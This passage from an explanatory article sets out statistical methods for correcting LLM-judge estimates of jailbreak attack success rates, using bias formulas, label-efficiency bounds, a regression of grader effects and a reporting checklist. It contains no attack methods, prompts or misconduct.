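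Fiedler derives the general size of this mistake. Write Δ for the judge's rate on model A minus its rate on model B. The error in A's corrected rate is

[α × Δsensitivity − (1 − α) × Δspecificity] / J

where J is the judge's value on model B. In the example this is 0.95 × 0.05/0.85, or 5.6 points. If J were 0.2, the same five-point difference in specificity would produce an error of 24 points.

Fiedler also tested this on real answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key, so their true accuracy is known. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points. The "borrowed" column applies the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models.

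| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, borrowed | Rogan–Gladen, own labels | Tuned prediction-powered, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

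In biology, Gemma 3 was slightly better, but the correction with borrowed error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Using each model's own error rates avoided this confident error, but with J for Gemma 3 at only 0.09 under one judge and 0.18 under the other, the intervals were about 100 points wide. The tuned prediction-powered method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but greatly overstated its lead.

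The reversal was already present in the raw biology scores, because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning and only 75% of Gemma 3's. The borrowed correction could not have caused it. When the same error rates are used to correct two models, the specificity cancels out and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, which is positive and so cannot change the gap's direction. Here the correction made the mistaken gap 2.6 times as large and made it look more trustworthy.

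Exam questions are very different from jailbreak grading, but the eight-grader comparison by Wan and colleagues allows a similar check on safety data. The published counts imply that the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful Llama 2 answers and wrongly flagged 6 of 498 harmless ones, for a fairly high J of 0.76. Applying those error rates to Llama 3 changes its measured ASR from 1.9% to 0.9%, although the human-graded rate is 5.0%. OpenAI's moderation filter has a J of 0.30 on Llama 2, and the same correction changes its Llama 3 ASR from 7.7% to 18.5%. Both corrections move the rate further from the human one. Twenty-two harmful answers are few for estimating sensitivity, but many real calibration sets would have no more.

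Fiedler recommends reporting J for each target model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to use the same error rates for both models. Sharing them can still mislead when the interval includes zero, as it did in maths for both judges, where the correction with shared error rates gave Qwen a lead that didn't exist.

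The remedy is to have people label some answers from every target model. With those labels, the tuned prediction-powered method works better with a poor judge, because its weight λ approaches zero as J does, and the estimate then relies on the human labels. The formula doesn't provide this protection without labels from the target model. Fiedler proves that if prediction-powered inference uses labels on another model's answers instead, and λ is set to keep the estimate unbiased, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

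### How many labels a judge can save

If every target model needs its own human labels, the judge is worth using only if it reduces how many. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. However many answers the judge grades, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. For the example judge, ρ² is 0.41 when 5% of answers are harmful, so each human label can do the work of at most 1.7. At a true rate of 60%, ρ² is 0.70 and the limit is 3.4.

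Their main theorem covers cases where the judge is right no more often than the target model succeeds at its task. Then ρ² can't exceed one half, and a judge can at best double the value of the labels. The theorem is meant for a new model that is more capable than its judge. In a safety test, "succeeding" means giving a safe answer, so the theorem applies when the judge agrees with people no more often than a grader that flags nothing would. The example judge just meets this condition when 5% of answers are harmful, because it agrees with people on 94.75% of answers and a grader that flags nothing would agree on 95%. The limit therefore applies to many judges, even capable ones, simply because harmful answers are rare. If the target model is safe 99% of the time, a judge has to agree with people on more than 99% of answers to escape the limit.

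Raw agreement is a poor guide to how many human labels a judge can save. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the best judge agreed with the human on 98.4% of answers, and its error counts give a ρ² of 0.66, so each human label combined with the judge's labels would be as informative as almost three human labels alone. The moderation filter agreed on 92.3%, but its ρ² was 0.04, so it would save almost no human labels.

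In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, a judge's yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the effective number of labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little.

The limit applies only to unbiased methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) accepts a small bias in exchange for less variance. Its method estimates the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed verdicts most likely, while keeping the judge's error rates within a range that the human labels support. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Applying the method separately to answers on which the judge was more and less confident lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%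 relative to the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. But a 30% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by only about 16%, which is not enough to make up for a bad calibration set.

### Estimating grader and model effects together

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, at the UK AI Security Institute, use a regression to estimate how graders and target models differ at the same time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest version is

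log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

P is the probability of a "harmful" verdict. The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, and the model variable is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. On this log-odds scale, 2β₁ is how much more readily the judge flags answers than the person, and 2β₂ is the difference between the models after adjusting for the difference between graders. The regression is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each effect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, the approach also works for rating scales and counts of mistakes.

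Researchers can add terms to the statistical model to answer other questions. An effect for each pairing of grader and language model shows whether a judge scores one model differently, for example because the two come from the same family. When there are several human graders and several judges, a hierarchical version estimates the average for each group and how far each grader departs from it. This helps when some graders have labelled only a few answers.

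The regression can also separate bias from noise. In one example, the graders agreed less than would be expected by chance. When Dubois and colleagues adjusted for each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness.

The simple version isn't suited to correcting an ASR, because it assumes that the judge shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every target model. The example judge raises the log-odds by 0.66 when the true rate is 5% and lowers them by 0.16 when the true rate is 60%, even though its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A regression with a term for each pairing of judge and target model can fit these different shifts, but a nonzero term then doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge with identical error rates on two models will appear to treat them differently if one is much more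 harmful than the other.

All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how to read the results but not how well the method corrects real safety scores. The method also needs human verdicts on answers from each target model. Without them, the regression relies on the assumption that the judge errs in the same way on the target model's answers as on the answers people have judged, and that assumption failed in Fiedler's tests.

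### What to label and report

A measured rate needs correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81, the same as the best judge in Wan and colleagues' comparison. When there was no real difference to find, standard tests on its raw verdicts still found one about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, such as each target model, with 15 as an absolute minimum. Thirty is too few when the ASR is near 5%, because a random sample of that size has a 21% chance of containing no harmful answers, and it then provides no information about what the judge misses. The table shows how many randomly sampled answers humans would need to label to reach a given margin with the example judge, using the tuned prediction-powered method and an unlimited supply of judged answers.

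| True rate and target margin | Human labels alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, ±2 points | 456 | 270 |
| 5%, ±1 point | 1,825 | 1,079 |
| 60%, ±5 points | 369 | 109 |

These numbers are for one target model. If a tester labels 250 answers from each of two models with rates near 5%, the margin on the difference is about ±3.1 points, so even after correction it would be hard to tell a model with a 5% rate from one with an 8% rate. Using the same requests for both models usually narrows this margin, because some of the chance variation cancels out.

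Arawjo suggests using ρ² as a guide to whether a judge is worth including. Above about 0.4 the saving is worthwhile, and below about 0.2 the tester should use the human labels alone. The tester also has to label answers that nobody used to improve the judge's prompt, even if that only meant reading a few disagreements and adjusting the wording. If the judge agrees perfectly with the human labels on a small sample, the correction will treat it as infallible. To prevent this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers per condition, one false positive and one false negative.

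If the ASR counts requests with at least one success among many tries, the tester has to check the judge's verdicts on whole requests instead of single answers. As calculated earlier, a judge with a 1% false positive rate per answer reports a false success for 63% of requests where all 100 tries failed, so its J for requests can't exceed 0.37, however well it does on single answers.

Corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so they cannot remove errors in those labels. In the study where two annotators rated 15.3% and 9.8% of the same answers as harmful, even a perfect correction would give 15.3% with the first annotator's labels and 9.8% with the second's.

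Fiedler and Arawjo both provide reporting checklists. Combined, and leaving out the details of the judge and rubric that Bin Safi's list already covers, they ask for:

- the raw rate, the corrected rate and the name of the correction
- a confidence interval, and which sources of uncertainty it includes
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each target model, with intervals
- for comparisons, the difference in J between the models, also with an interval
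- ρ² and the number of human labels that the combined data are worth
- how the tester chose the answers to label, which target model they came from, and whether they played any part in tuning the judge
- who labelled them, how often the labellers agreed, and how the tester settled disagreements.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a two-by-two table of human and judge labels for each target model provides most of these figures. Readers can also use the table to apply a different correction without asking for the data.
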